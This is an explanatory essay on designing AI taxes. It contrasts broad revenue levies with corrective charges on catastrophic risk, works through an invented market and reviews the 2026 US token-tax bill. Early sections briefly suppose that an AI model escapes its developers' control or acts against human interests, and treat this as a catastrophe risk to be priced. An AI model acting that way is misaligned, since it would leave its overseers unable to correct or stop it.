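# Choosing a tax base for AI: raising revenue or pricing catastrophic risk

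## Two reasons to tax AI and what each asks of the tax base

An AI tax is a compulsory payment to government on the development, sale or use of artificial intelligence. The idea grew out of the "robot tax", an older proposal to charge firms that replace workers with machines. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the idea moved within a few years from academic debate to discussions among US lawmakers, state governments and AI companies. Some supporters want the tax to raise money for public budgets that depend heavily on taxing wages, while others want it to make AI companies pay for the dangers they impose on everyone else, including catastrophe.

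Two hypothetical lawmakers, Reyes and Holm, each draft a bill to tax AI use. Reyes expects AI to put people in her district out of work, and she wants a fund to support and retrain them. She would tax nearly everything people do with a chatbot, including asking for recipes and holiday plans, because there is a lot of this use and most of it would continue after a small price rise. Holm worries that somebody will use an AI model to build a biological weapon, or that a model will escape its developers' control, and he wants companies to have a financial reason to make either event less likely. He would tax only the few kinds of use that add to the danger, and he would consider the tax a success if it raised almost nothing because those uses had mostly stopped.

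They disagree about the tax base, which is what a government taxes, such as tokens, sales, profits or tonnes of waste. Both bills are deployment levies, which are taxes or charges on the use of AI models after training. A government could measure that use by tokens, calls (requests that software sends to a model), users or sales. A token is the unit of text or data, often a word or part of one, in which AI providers measure and bill use. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, note that providers already count tokens for billing, which should make a token tax fairly easy to run, but that each company defines its own tokens, so the same prompt can produce different counts on different models. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining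 How Is Elusive* (2026) that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble."

A government also has to choose between a per-unit rate, which is a fixed sum for each token or call, and a percentage rate, which is a share of the price paid. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage rate, under which a 10% tax on a $1 bill comes to 10 cents. If the price of a token halves, a percentage tax on that token raises half as much, while a per-unit tax raises the same amount.

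### Raising money at the lowest cost

Reyes can point to the public accounts. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget estimates for the US Congress, expects the federal government to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026 and $404 billion in corporate taxes, as Bloomberg Government reported. If AI takes over paid work, the larger sum is the one at risk. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive a ceiling on what any tax on labour can raise, as a share of the economy's output:

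maximum share = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly people's hours of work respond to take-home pay. With ε at 0.5, the ceiling is half of output when capital earns a third of all income and about 18% when it earns four fifths. It is uncertain whether capital's share will grow like that. The Budget Office's 2024 report on AI left open the possibility that new jobs would make up for the lost ones.

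Reyes's bill is a revenue levy, a tax meant to raise money with as little change in behaviour as possible, because a lost sale helps nobody. Suppose a tax raises the price of an AI service from $1.00 to $1.10. A customer who values the service at $1.05 stops buying it, even though the provider could have supplied it for $1.00. The government collects nothing on the lost sale, and five cents of value disappears. The total value lost when a tax stops worthwhile activity like this is called its efficiency loss, or deadweight loss.

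Its size depends on elasticity, the percentage by which use falls when its price rises by one per cent. A base with low elasticity is inelastic. For a small tax, and a provider whose costs per unit stay the same, a good approximation is:

efficiency loss ≈ ½ × elasticity × (tax rate)² × spending

The tax stops purchases worth elasticity × tax rate × spending. The value lost on each one ranges from zero, for customers who barely wanted the service at the old price, to the full amount of the tax, for those who almost kept buying. The average loss is about half the tax, and multiplying it by the value of the stopped purchases gives the formula.

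If yearly spending on AI services is $100 billion and the elasticity is 0.5 (both invented figures), a 10% tax reduces use by 5%, raises $9.5 billion and causes an efficiency loss of $250 million. Doubling the rate to 20% raises revenue to $18 billion but quadruples the loss to $1 billion. If Reyes instead exempts half the market and charges 20% on the remaining $50 billion, she collects $9 billion, slightly less than under the 10% tax on the whole market, and the loss is $500 million, twice as large. To raise a given sum, she should therefore tax widely at a low rate. Because the loss is also proportional to elasticity, she should look for uses that people will not give up.

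The same reasoning applies when the government taxes several goods at different rates. Raising one more dollar from a good loses value roughly equal to the good's elasticity times its current tax rate. If that loss is higher for translation services than for coding assistants, the government can raise the same revenue with less loss by shifting some of the tax from translation to coding. It should stop when the loss per extra dollar is the same for both. At that point, a good with half the elasticity of another is taxed at twice the rate, and use of every good has fallen by the same percentage.

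The mathematician Frank Ramsey derived the equal-percentage result in *A Contribution to the Theory of Taxation* (1927). Textbooks usually shorten his conclusion to "tax goods in inverse proportion to their elasticity of demand", but Prosper Australia, a group that campaigns for land taxes, objects that he never wrote this. His formula for small taxes adds the reciprocals of the demand and supply elasticities. A good whose supply does not fall when it is taxed is therefore as suitable a tax base as one whose demand does not fall, and if such a good exists, Ramsey would have the government raise all its revenue from it.

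Ramsey assumed that everyone was alike, which matters to a lawmaker who wants to help the unemployed. Stiglitz, in *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation*, calls Ramsey's recommendation "distinctly unpleasant" because the goods that people cannot give up include the necessities of the poor. He also shows that a government should tax pure profits, or rents (returns above the minimum needed to get someone to do the business), before it imposes taxes that distort purchases. For today's economies, many public-finance economists prefer to tax most goods at one rate and redistribute through taxes on earnings. Korinek and Lockwood accept that view for now, but think Ramsey's differentiated rates could become appropriate again if AI erodes earnings.

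They also qualify "broad" by saying that a revenue levy should fall on final use by consumers and exempt use by businesses, because taxing a firm's inputs distorts how it produces everything else. Holm could hardly accept that exemption, since a business can run a dangerous system too. All these calculations depend on the elasticity, which I set at 0.5 above to make the arithmetic easy. Irwin and colleagues list the efficiency loss from a token tax among the things economists have yet to model.

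### Charging for the harm of the next unit

Holm's case starts from a different failure. In 1920 Pigou argued that markets go wrong when prices leave out costs that fall on bystanders. Industrial smoke was one of his examples. The factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the dirt that lands on the neighbours, so the factory makes more smoke than it would if its owner paid for everything. A tax can add the missing cost to the price, as Faivre and Cen summarise the argument. A tax set to make people pay for the harm they cause others is called a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax.

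The right tax rate is the marginal damage, the expected harm to others from one more unit of the activity. Suppose each unit does a dollar of harm, and the tax rises from zero a cent at a time. Each increase leads a few users to stop. Those who stop when the tax reaches 30 cents valued each unit at about 30 cents more than it cost to supply, so for each unit they give up, society loses 30 cents of value and avoids a dollar of damage. Further increases bring a net gain until the tax reaches a dollar. Above that, the tax prevents uses whose net value was greater than the harm they would have done.

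The best rate is a dollar regardless of elasticity. If more people give up at each step, the tax does more good, but the best rate stays the same. Reyes, by contrast, sets her rates by elasticity and treats every user who leaves as a loss.

A tax on AI use should be based on marginal damage, the harm that one more hour of use adds, rather than on average harm. Suppose that releasing a certain model adds $900 million to expected damage, however much people use it, because thieves might copy it. Suppose each hour of use then adds another $1. Over 100 million hours the total is $1 billion, an average of $10 an hour. A $10 charge would deter a user who valued an hour at $6 above its cost, but would prevent only $1 of harm. The correct charge on use is therefore $1. The $900 million comes from the decision to release the model, and only a charge or rule that applies to that decision can influence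 it. Faivre and Cen similarly hold that a tax close to the customer suits harm that grows with use, while harm that is hard to reverse and arises in production calls for a tax further upstream.

The government's need for money is an equally bad guide for setting the charge. A treasury short of $2 billion might set it at $20 an hour, and one with a surplus might drop it, but another hour would do a dollar of harm in either case. Corrective taxes also raise only limited revenue, as Korinek and Lockwood warn. They recommend taxing harmful side effects because it makes the economy more efficient.

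### Catastrophic risk and who pays for it

Catastrophic AI risk here means the chance of very large and irreversible damage from severe misuse or loss of control. Severe misuse means people use AI to cause such damage, for example by designing a weapon that kills a significant part of the population. Loss of control means AI systems act against human interests and people cannot stop them. Faivre and Cen use the same two categories, and they conclude that AI firms keep the gains from frontier development but leave the cost of catastrophic risk out of their decisions about what to release and how far to scale.

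Companies would bear some of the damage from a catastrophe. Their staff would be among the victims, and even a near miss could ruin the business. But a company can lose only what it owns. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand each year of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected damage, probability multiplied by size, is $10 billion a year. A firm worth $500 billion that would be wiped out by its part in the catastrophe faces an expected loss of $500 million a year, so 95% of the expected cost falls on other people. Lawsuits afterward cannot close that gap, because the firm would not have the money to pay, and in the worst cases there would be no courts to hear the claims. This gap is the argument for a risk charge, a corrective tax on the expected damage from a possible catastrophe, which companies pay before any catastrophe happens.

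Nobody can measure that expected damage directly. Faivre and Cen call the probabilities and the expected harm inherently speculative, and Holm needs the change in expected harm from one more unit of use, which is even harder to estimate. In practice he would have to choose a proxy base, a measurable quantity taxed in place of the harm itself. A poor proxy taxes dangerous activity too little or harmless activity too much, and can easily do both.

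Faivre and Cen also argue, less convincingly, that the possibility of catastrophe already harms society through fear and the response to it, even if no catastrophe occurs. That harm may be real, but it would be a strange base for a risk charge because fear depends on publicity as well as danger. Faivre and Cen themselves note that developers often benefit from claiming that their models are more powerful than others.

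### One instrument per target

Could Reyes and Holm share a bill? The standard answer comes from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, Tinbergen (1952) reversed the usual economic model by taking the desired results as given and solving for the policies that would produce them. This led to the rule of one instrument per target: reaching several independent policy targets takes at least as many independent instruments.

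In the earlier example of a $100 billion market with an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% tax on all use raises the $9.5 billion Reyes needs. Holm wants the most dangerous use to fall by a fifth, which takes a 40% tax if that use responds to price as other use does. Applied to all use, a 40% tax raises $32 billion, more than three times what Reyes needs. The efficiency loss on the whole market, before counting any harm avoided, is about $4 billion, sixteen times the loss at 10%, though the approximation is rougher for a tax this large. A single rate cannot meet both targets, but adding a second instrument, such as a separate charge on the dangerous use, would let each lawmaker meet their target.

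There must be enough instruments, and they must also be linearly independent, meaning that they can have separate effects (Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett, 2011, *The theory of economic policy*). A tax per token on providers and another on their customers are nominally two instruments, but both raise the price of the same tokens, so together they do nothing that one larger tax could not.

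The rule is also less restrictive than it sounds. It applies only to independent targets, and if Reyes had happened to need $32 billion, a single rate would have met both her target and Holm's. The instruments also don't all have to be taxes. Holm could replace his levy with a required licence or safety test before release, leaving Reyes free to tax tokens as she pleased. A government that has only one instrument can stop insisting on exact targets and choose the setting that misses them least badly, an approach Acocella and colleagues credit to the econometrician Henri Theil. For a shared AI levy, this means a compromise rate with some loss on both sides.

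Robert Lucas raised a more awkward objection in 1976. Tinbergen's equations assume that the public will keep behaving as it has, but people change what they do when they see a policy coming. For example, Irwin and colleagues expect providers to respond to a token tax by packing text into fewer tokens, which they rather welcome because it should save energy. Under a per-unit tax, Reyes would then lose revenue, and Holm would see the same dangerous request taxed less.

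### Compensation and regulators' budgets

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity, to redistribute gains and costs that fall unevenly, and to fund regulators. The last two come up constantly in this debate, but they are mainly uses of revenue. A dollar pays for the same retraining of a displaced worker whether it comes from a token tax or a beer tax. Reyes's fund is also a use of revenue, so it needs a tax base that raises enough money.

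Redistribution matters somewhat to the choice of base, because the base affects whether rich or poor households end up paying. But government spending can offset much of this effect. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a flat-rate tax combined with an equal payment to everybody takes a larger net share from people with higher incomes.

Regulators cost little to fund. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that houses the government's centre for testing AI models, requested $73 million for its AI work for fiscal 2027, according to Faivre and Cen. A 0.1 per cent tax on a $100 billion market would raise about $100 million. To make sure regulators receive the money, lawmakers can earmark it, which means reserving it by law for a stated purpose. Congress did something close to this with tobacco, where fees on the regulated companies help pay for the Food and Drug Administration's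 oversight of them. Lawmakers could earmark revenue from either Reyes's broad tax or Holm's narrow one.

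## One levy on ordinary and dangerous use: a worked example

Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a commentary for the Tax Policy Center, that governments will find it hard to slow AI down and raise serious money with the same tax because the two aims "pull in opposite directions". If customers respond to the tax by using much less AI, there is little left to tax, and if they carry on as before, the tax raises money but hardly slows AI. A tax on the computing power used for training, for example, discourages training, and its base shrinks further as training becomes more efficient. A tax on windfall profits would avoid the conflict, because taxing a true windfall leaves the investment worth making, but today's tax system has trouble capturing such profits. Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital more effectively across the whole economy.

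Their argument is about AI use as a whole, but Holm worries about only a small part of it. A levy on all use might still reduce that part while raising money for Reyes's fund. The made-up market below shows how well this would work.

### An invented market

Suppose people buy 1,000 units of AI use a year at a price of 1, which is also what each unit costs to supply. Of these, 990 are harmless. The other 10 are dangerous, and each adds 50 to the expected damage to other people. At the starting price, harmless use has a price elasticity of 1 and dangerous use 0.2, assuming that a small price rise will not deter someone trying to build a weapon. All these figures are invented.

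Demand falls in a straight line as the tax rises. With a tax of t on each unit:

harmless use = 990 × (1 − t)

dangerous use = 10 × (1 − 0.2t)

Harmless use therefore stops completely at a tax of 1, and dangerous use at a tax of 5. With no tax, expected damage is 500 a year, half of what customers spend.

If Holm had to tax all use at one rate and set it at the average damage of 0.50 per unit (500 divided by 1,000 units), harmless use would fall by half and dangerous use by a tenth. The tax would avoid 50 of damage but cause an efficiency loss of 124, leaving society 74 worse off than with no tax.

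To find the best uniform rate, suppose the tax is already t and Holm raises it by one more cent. Harmless use falls by 9.9 units and dangerous use by 0.02. Society loses t of value on each of those units, or 9.92 × t in all. It also avoids 0.02 × 50 = 1 of damage. Holm should keep going until the loss equals the gain, at t = 1/9.92, or about 0.10. In general:

best uniform rate = sum of (responsiveness × damage per unit) / sum of responsiveness

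Responsiveness is the number of units a group gives up for each 1 of tax, which is 990 for the harmless users and 2 for the dangerous ones. The rule comes from *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (Diamond 1973), a study of congested facilities. The best single price exceeds the cost of supply by a weighted average of the harms people cause, with more weight on people who respond more to the price. Dangerous users make up 1% of this market but only 0.2% of its responsiveness, so the best rate is a fifth of the average damage.

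At 0.10, the levy avoids about 10 of damage and causes an efficiency loss of about 5, for a net gain of about 5. If Holm could charge dangerous use alone, a charge of 5 or more would end that use. This would avoid all 500 of damage, and the dangerous users would lose 25 of value, for a net gain of 475. The best uniform levy achieves about 1% of that gain.

Reyes needs 200 for her fund. A uniform tax at rate t raises t × (1,000 − 992t), which reaches 200 at a rate of about 0.275. At that rate, dangerous use falls by 5.5%. Both lawmakers get what they wanted if one charge ends dangerous use and a general levy applies to the rest. The general rate must then be about 0.281, slightly higher because the dangerous users no longer contribute.

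| Policy | Revenue | Fall in dangerous use | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform levy at average damage, 0.50 | 252 | 10% | −74 |
| Best uniform corrective levy, 0.10 | 91 | 2% | 5 |
| Uniform levy that raises 200, 0.275 | 200 | 5.5% | −10 |
| Charge of 5 or more on dangerous use only | 0 | 100% | 475 |
| That charge plus a general levy of 0.281 | 200 | 100% | 436 |

Net gain is damage avoided minus efficiency loss. It leaves out any good the government does with the money.

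In this market, the conflict Gordon and Patel describe is milder than they suggest. Until the rate reaches about 0.50, where revenue peaks at 252, every increase both raises more money and cuts more use. The levy that raises 200 reduces total use by 27%, which would count as slowing AI by most standards. Holm would object that about 272 of the 273 units it eliminates are harmless.

### Changing the assumptions

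The results depend heavily on the guess that dangerous users barely respond to price. If their elasticity were 1, the same as everyone else's, the best uniform rate would be 0.50 and the net gain 125, out of a possible 495. If it were 2, a levy of 0.50 would end dangerous use. The net gain would be 374 out of a possible 498, and the levy would raise 248, more than Reyes needs. Half of harmless use would still disappear, but one levy would have served both of them fairly well.

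The better guess probably depends on the type of danger. A 10% price rise will hardly deter a terrorist group, but a company that runs thousands of poorly supervised AI agents because they are cheap might cut back quickly. If loss of control is most likely to begin at such companies, a broad levy does more for safety than the example suggests.

If the elasticity of harmless use were 0.2, Reyes could raise 200 at a rate of only 0.21, with a much smaller efficiency loss. Holm would get less from Reyes's bill than before, because dangerous use would fall by only 4% at that rate. He would prefer a uniform rate of 0.50, but even that would gain only 25 out of a possible 475.

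Diamond's rule also assumes that each person's demand depends only on price, which is often untrue on a crowded road. Struyven (2012) works through a case with two road users in *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, a set of MIT teaching notes. One cares about the toll and the other about traffic. A toll keeps the first off the road, and the second then drives more because there is less traffic. The best toll is zero, even though each harms the other by driving. Diamond concluded more generally that the price should be lower when the people who do the most harm respond little to price and strongly to congestion. AI services can also be congested when computing capacity is short. If a levy drove away ordinary customers and the service became faster, a dangerous user who cared more about speed than price might use it more. The best uniform rate would then be below 0.10.

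### When a charge becomes a ban

In the invented market, the corrective tax on dangerous use is 50 a unit, but no dangerous user would pay more than 5. Reyes can therefore expect the tax to end dangerous use and raise no money. The result would be the same if the damage were 50,000. When the damage from a use far exceeds what anyone would pay for it, a corrective tax has the same effect as a ban.

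Holm doesn't need an accurate estimate of the damage, as long as he is sure it is above 5.

Errors in the damage estimate matter much more under a uniform levy. At a damage of 50, a tax of 5 on everything would close the market, avoiding 500 of damage but destroying 520 of value. That is a net loss of 20, so the low rate of 0.10 is better. At a damage of 53, closing the market would bring a net gain of 10, while the best low rate would gain less than 6. This small change in a very uncertain estimate moves the best uniform levy from 10% to a rate that shuts down AI use altogether. Calculations based on small changes in the rate, like Diamond's, miss this jump. At a damage of 500, closing the market gains 4,480, while a charge on dangerous use alone gains 4,975. The difference of 495 is the value harmless users get from AI beyond what it costs. Raising revenue and reducing risk conflict here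 because the uniform levy that best reduces the risk raises no money.

These results also depend on the straight-line demand curve. Suppose instead that the elasticities are constant at every price. The results for a uniform levy don't change much, since a rate of about 0.25 raises 200 and reduces dangerous use by about 4%. But a charge of 50 on dangerous use now reduces it by only 54%, because some buyers will pay almost anything. The charge raises about 228, more than Reyes's whole target, from people who continue dangerous projects.

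Many people would find that revenue distasteful. Sandmo (2003), in *Environmental Taxation and Revenue for Development*, calls the objection that governments should not earn money from harmful activities "a complete misunderstanding of the role of incentives". For ordinary pollution he is right, because a factory that still pollutes after paying for the damage is producing something worth more than the damage. His reply is weaker when the damage is a catastrophe, because the payment cannot compensate the people who die. If Holm thinks his most dangerous users can easily afford the levy, he should ask for a ban.

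### Keeping the two taxes apart

The two-instrument solution follows a more general result that the Norwegian economist Agnar Sandmo published in 1975. He asked how a government should tax several goods when it needs revenue and one of the goods harms other people. In its simplest form, his answer is a pair of formulas, with each tax written as a share of the price including tax:

tax on a harmless good = (1 − μ) / elasticity

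tax on the harmful good = (1 − μ) / elasticity + μ × (marginal damage / price)

The first term is the Ramsey revenue levy. The second is a corrective tax that appears only in the formula for the harmful good, a result economists call the additivity property. μ is the value of a dollar in private hands relative to its value to a government that has to raise it through distorting taxes. If the government can raise money without distortion, μ equals 1, the revenue terms vanish, and only the corrective tax remains.

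These formulas assume that the demand for each good does not depend on the other's price and that the harm does not change what people buy. *A note on optimal taxation in the presence of externalities* (Shinotsuka and Sumino, 2005) drops both assumptions. The formula for the harmful good becomes more complicated, but the harm still does not enter the formula for the harmless one.

In the invented market, at the general rate of 0.281, raising one more dollar costs harmless users about $1.64, so μ is about 0.61. The corrective term is then 0.61 × 50, or about 30 a unit, which is well below the full damage of 50 but still six times what it takes to end dangerous use. Jacobs and de Mooij (2015) report the standard result that a government relying on distorting taxes should divide the corrective tax by the cost of raising a dollar. *Second-Best Pollution Taxes* points out that the harmful good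 also carries its share of the revenue levy, so the total tax on it can exceed the damage. The difference between the tax on the harmful good and the tax on the harmless one is still below the damage.

*A note on optimal taxation in the presence of externalities* (Kopczuk 2003) showed that a government can separate the two terms in this way whatever other taxes it has, including an income tax with rising rates. The government first puts the corrective tax on the harmful good. It then treats the corrected price as the true price, subtracts the corrective tax's revenue from its revenue target, and solves an ordinary revenue problem as if the harm did not exist. With straight-line demand, Holm's charge raises nothing, so Reyes still has to raise her 200 through the general levy of 0.281. With constant elasticities, his charge raises 228, which exceeds her target, so she needs no general levy.

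The two steps affect each other, as Kopczuk acknowledges, because the right corrective tax depends on μ, and μ depends on how much revenue still has to be raised. *Is There a Principle of Targeting in Environmental Taxation?* finds that the additivity property fails when a government has one uniform tax on all goods and a dedicated tax on emissions, which is very close to a token levy with a separate risk charge. Reyes and Holm would therefore have to set their rates together. In the invented market this hardly matters, because ending dangerous use moves her rate only from 0.275 to 0.281.

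A more serious difficulty is that Kopczuk's result requires the government to be able to tax the harmful good directly. In a counterexample he cites from Jerry Green and Eytan Sheshinski, two people harm each other by what they consume, and the separation fails because the government has to tax both at the same rate. AI use looks like that counterexample, since requests for help with a pathogen and with homework are both billed as tokens. Kopczuk also warns that his conclusion may not hold once people evade or avoid taxes and the government has to pay to administer them. Someone planning an attack would presumably be willing to disguise it to avoid a tax.

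### How much a proxy is worth

Holm will probably have to tax a proxy base, so he would like to know how good it is. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018 working paper, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) offers a simple measure. The method plots the harm each product does against the quantity the government can tax, then fits the best straight line through the points. The line gives the best tax rates. Its R², the share of the variation in harm that the line explains, is also the share of the possible gain that the proxy achieves. A perfect proxy scores 1, and the baseline, a tax at the same rate on every product set at the average harm, scores 0.

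They applied this to US fuel-economy rules, which in effect tax cars according to how much fuel they burn per mile. A car's lifetime carbon emissions also depend on how far people drive it before they scrap it, which varies a lot between models. The R² was 0.29, so the rules achieve between a quarter and a third of the gain from a policy that also counts lifetime mileage. Other proxies did far better. Laboratory tests of fuel economy differ from performance on the road, but a policy based on an older, noisier test still achieved more than 95% of the possible gain.

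The measure is valid only if demand is linear between the tax that the proxy produces and the ideal one, the errors in the tax are unrelated to how strongly buyers respond, and close substitutes do not have similar errors. When responsiveness varies with the errors, Jacobsen and colleagues give more weight to products whose buyers respond more, much as Diamond did.

For extreme harms the first condition fails badly. Suppose Holm taxes a category such as advanced biology, which contains all 10 dangerous units and 90 harmless ones. Because most of the category is harmless, it predicts harm poorly, with an R² of about 0.09, or 0.02 with the weights. But a charge of 5 on the whole category would end the dangerous use, at a cost of 25 to the dangerous users and 45 to the harmless ones. The net gain is 430, about nine tenths of what a perfectly aimed charge achieves. R² is misleading here because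 it is valid only if use keeps falling in a straight line up to a tax of 50, and use cannot fall below zero. For dangers like these, Holm should worry less about statistical fit than about whether the category contains nearly all the dangerous use. If it contained only half, the gain would drop to about 193, and less if dangerous users learned to stay outside the category.

Economists have also studied how well a uniform tax corrects a real harm that varies widely between users. In *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, Knittel and Sandler (2013) examined a petrol tax as a way to correct for the carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides in car exhaust. Cars can emit very different amounts of these pollutants per gallon. Knittel and Sandler used roughly 120 million observations from California's emissions tests of older cars, which also record mileage. Petrol rose from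 about $1.35 to $3.20 a gallon during the period, so they could see which drivers cut back.

Owners of dirty cars reduced their driving most. When the fuel cost of driving rose by 10%, the quarter of cars with the highest nitrogen oxide emissions covered about 2.9% fewer miles, while the cleanest quarter covered slightly more. Part of this difference arose because older cars are dirtier and their owners respond more to price. Poorer drivers also seem to respond more, and some households switched to the more economical of their two cars. Together, these explanations accounted for only part of the difference.

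The pattern raises the best uniform tax, by the same logic that lowered it in the invented market. The average damage in 1998 was 61 cents a gallon, or 86 cents when weighted by responsiveness, as Diamond's rule requires. But the higher tax achieved little more than the lower one. Averaged over 1998 to 2008, a tax equal to the average damage left 73% of the efficiency loss from untaxed pollution in place, and the best uniform tax left 70%. Even the best uniform tax was far too low for the few very dirty cars that did much of the harm, and it was too high for more than 72% of vehicles. The published version, *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler 2018), reports that the best uniform tax addresses less than a third of the loss.

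The working paper also gives a formula for the remaining loss, for cases where harm per mile follows a lognormal distribution, a common shape in which most values are small and a few are very large:

share of the loss that remains = 1 − e^(−σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the logarithm of harm, a measure of how unevenly the harm is spread. Knittel and Sandler estimated it at 1.47, which implies that 77% of the loss remains, roughly in line with their simulations. If σ² were twice as large, about 95% would remain. Nobody has measured σ² for AI, but it would probably be much larger than for cars, because every petrol car pollutes a little while most conversations with a chatbot have no plausible connection to a catastrophe. Cars are also an easier case because drivers of the dirtiest ones respond most to price.

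Varying the tax by place helped only slightly. When Knittel and Sandler let the rate differ by county, 65% of the loss remained. When they let it vary with the car's age, 34% remained, and with both, 27%. Age is a crude guide to pollution, since cars of the same age differ a good deal, but it is easy to observe and separates many of the worst cars from the rest. Knittel and Sandler also tried removing the dirtiest cars from the road and taxing the others uniformly. Without the dirtiest 1%, the uniform tax eliminated 38% of the loss, up from 30%. Holm could read that as support for banning the most dangerous uses first.

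### When one levy is enough

A single levy works well when every unit does about the same harm. A gallon of petrol, for example, releases much the same amount of carbon dioxide in any engine. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* notes that petrol taxes target greenhouse gases but are only a weak proxy for air pollution. In the invented market, suppose the 500 of damage were spread evenly, so that each of the 1,000 units did 0.50 of harm. A uniform tax of 0.50 would then be right for everybody. It would produce a net gain of 124 and raise 252, enough for Reyes's fund with some left over to cut other taxes. Some costs of AI may be spread like this, such as the electricity needed to process a token, which presumably depends much more on the model than on whether the user is planning a crime.

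The two aims can also coincide by chance. If Reyes needed to raise only 91, she would choose a rate of 0.10, which is also the best uniform rate for Holm, though it would reduce dangerous use by only 2%. The match would not last as AI use grew. If all use doubled and the mix stayed the same, the best corrective rate would still be 0.10, but Reyes could raise her 91 with a rate of less than 0.05.

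Knittel and Sandler describe another favourable case, in which owners of clean cars drive the same distance whatever petrol costs. The government can then set the tax at the damage done by the dirty cars without any efficiency loss among the clean drivers. If harmless AI users were equally unresponsive to price, a tax of 5 on every unit would end dangerous use and raise 4,950. But the tax would also multiply the price of a harmless unit by six, and at that price most people would write their own emails instead of using AI.

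## Token tax proposals of 2025 and 2026: a base chosen for revenue

On 6 August 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced a bill in line with Reyes's views. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) would "impose a tax on artificial intelligence token usage" and set up a Work Protection Administration inside the Department of Labor, according to the U.S. Congress's official record. The House referred it to the Committee on Education and Workforce and to Ways and Means, the committee that writes tax law. PRIA, a service that tracks how bills affect household finances, lists three co-sponsors and no votes in its unofficial summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. All four backers are Democrats in a House with a Republican majority, and the bill lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027. It is therefore unlikely to become law in its present form, but it specifies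 many details that other proposals leave open.

### How the House bill works

Under the bill described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), each company would pay either 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services and from certain transactions with affiliated companies, whichever is larger. Those rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and both rise if it goes higher.

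Despite the bill's stated purpose, most companies would probably pay the revenue tax. A company that earns $10 billion by selling tokens at their market value would owe $200 million under the token calculation and $300 million under the revenue calculation. The token calculation gives the larger amount only if the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the taxable revenue, or $15 billion in this example.

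That could happen when a company gives AI away or bundles it with something else. Suppose a company's only product is a $30-a-month office suite with an AI assistant, and each customer uses tokens worth $6. If the company reports $6 of the price as AI revenue, it owes 18 cents. If it claims that only $2 of the price is for AI, the revenue tax falls to 6 cents, so it owes the token tax of 12 cents instead, which is still a third less than 18 cents. Setting both rates at 3% would remove the incentive to under-report.

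Casar gives a different reason for the double calculation. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, he says it stops companies "rapidly changing the definition of a token" to avoid tax. This would be a serious problem for a tax of a fixed amount per token, but it matters much less here because the bill taxes the value of tokens. A company that splits the same text into half as many tokens at twice the price reports the same value. Casar's earlier plan, in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), had a different safeguard and would have measured both the number of tokens and the computing power used to train and run the models.

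Accounts of the bill differ on which tokens count. The press release from Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), refers to tokens sold, while PRIA refers to tokens processed. If PRIA is right, a company that uses its own model to write software for itself would have to count those tokens. Reyes might gain a little money, but Holm would care far more, because a loss of control could begin inside the company that built the model, before it had sold any tokens.

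Casar chose to tax revenue rather than profit so that the tax would work even if employers lay people off before AI companies make money. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue of options by a Vanderbilt University policy researcher who endorsed Casar's bill. The drawback is that a revenue tax takes no account of costs. A firm that hosts other developers' models and keeps 5 cents of profit on each dollar of sales would lose 60% of that profit to a 3% tax, unless it raised its prices. A developer with a 50% margin would lose 6% of its profit.

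### A rate tied to unemployment

PRIA says the bill uses the U-4 measure, which counts the officially unemployed and people who have given up looking because they think there is no work. Casar argues that AI use will grow as AI causes unemployment, so the tax will bring in more money just when the government needs it.

The connection is looser than he suggests. A recession unrelated to AI would also raise the rate. If AI sales boomed without causing layoffs, the companies would still pay, though at the lowest rate. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says in the press release that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. That is true only if the prediction fails because demand for AI is weak.

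For Holm, unemployment is as poor a guide to the tax rate as the treasury's need for money. Because this bill ties the rate to unemployment, it would tax the same dangerous request more in a recession than in a boom. Casar doesn't claim otherwise, and his article lists safety rules against "out-of-control AI" among the other policies Congress will need. In practice, this means using a separate policy for each goal.

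All the revenue would go into a trust fund for the new agency, according to PRIA. The agency would give grants to states, local governments, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 areas of work, including child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to be full-time (at least 30 hours a week) and come with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to 20% of the fund could pay for training each year. Casar, who compares relying on training during mass unemployment to "offering swimming lessons to passengers of the Titanic," wants it to be only part of the response.

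Casar's stated goal is to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them, which would take a tax rate far above 3%. In the $100 billion market used earlier, a 3% tax raises about $3 billion. If each public job costs $60,000 with benefits (an invented figure), that pays for 50,000 jobs. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so offsetting one percentage point of unemployment would mean employing 1.7 million people at $102 billion a year, slightly more than total AI spending in this market. If AI spending grew to $1 trillion, a tax of about 10% would cover that one point, but not unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression, which Casar says he wants to prepare for.

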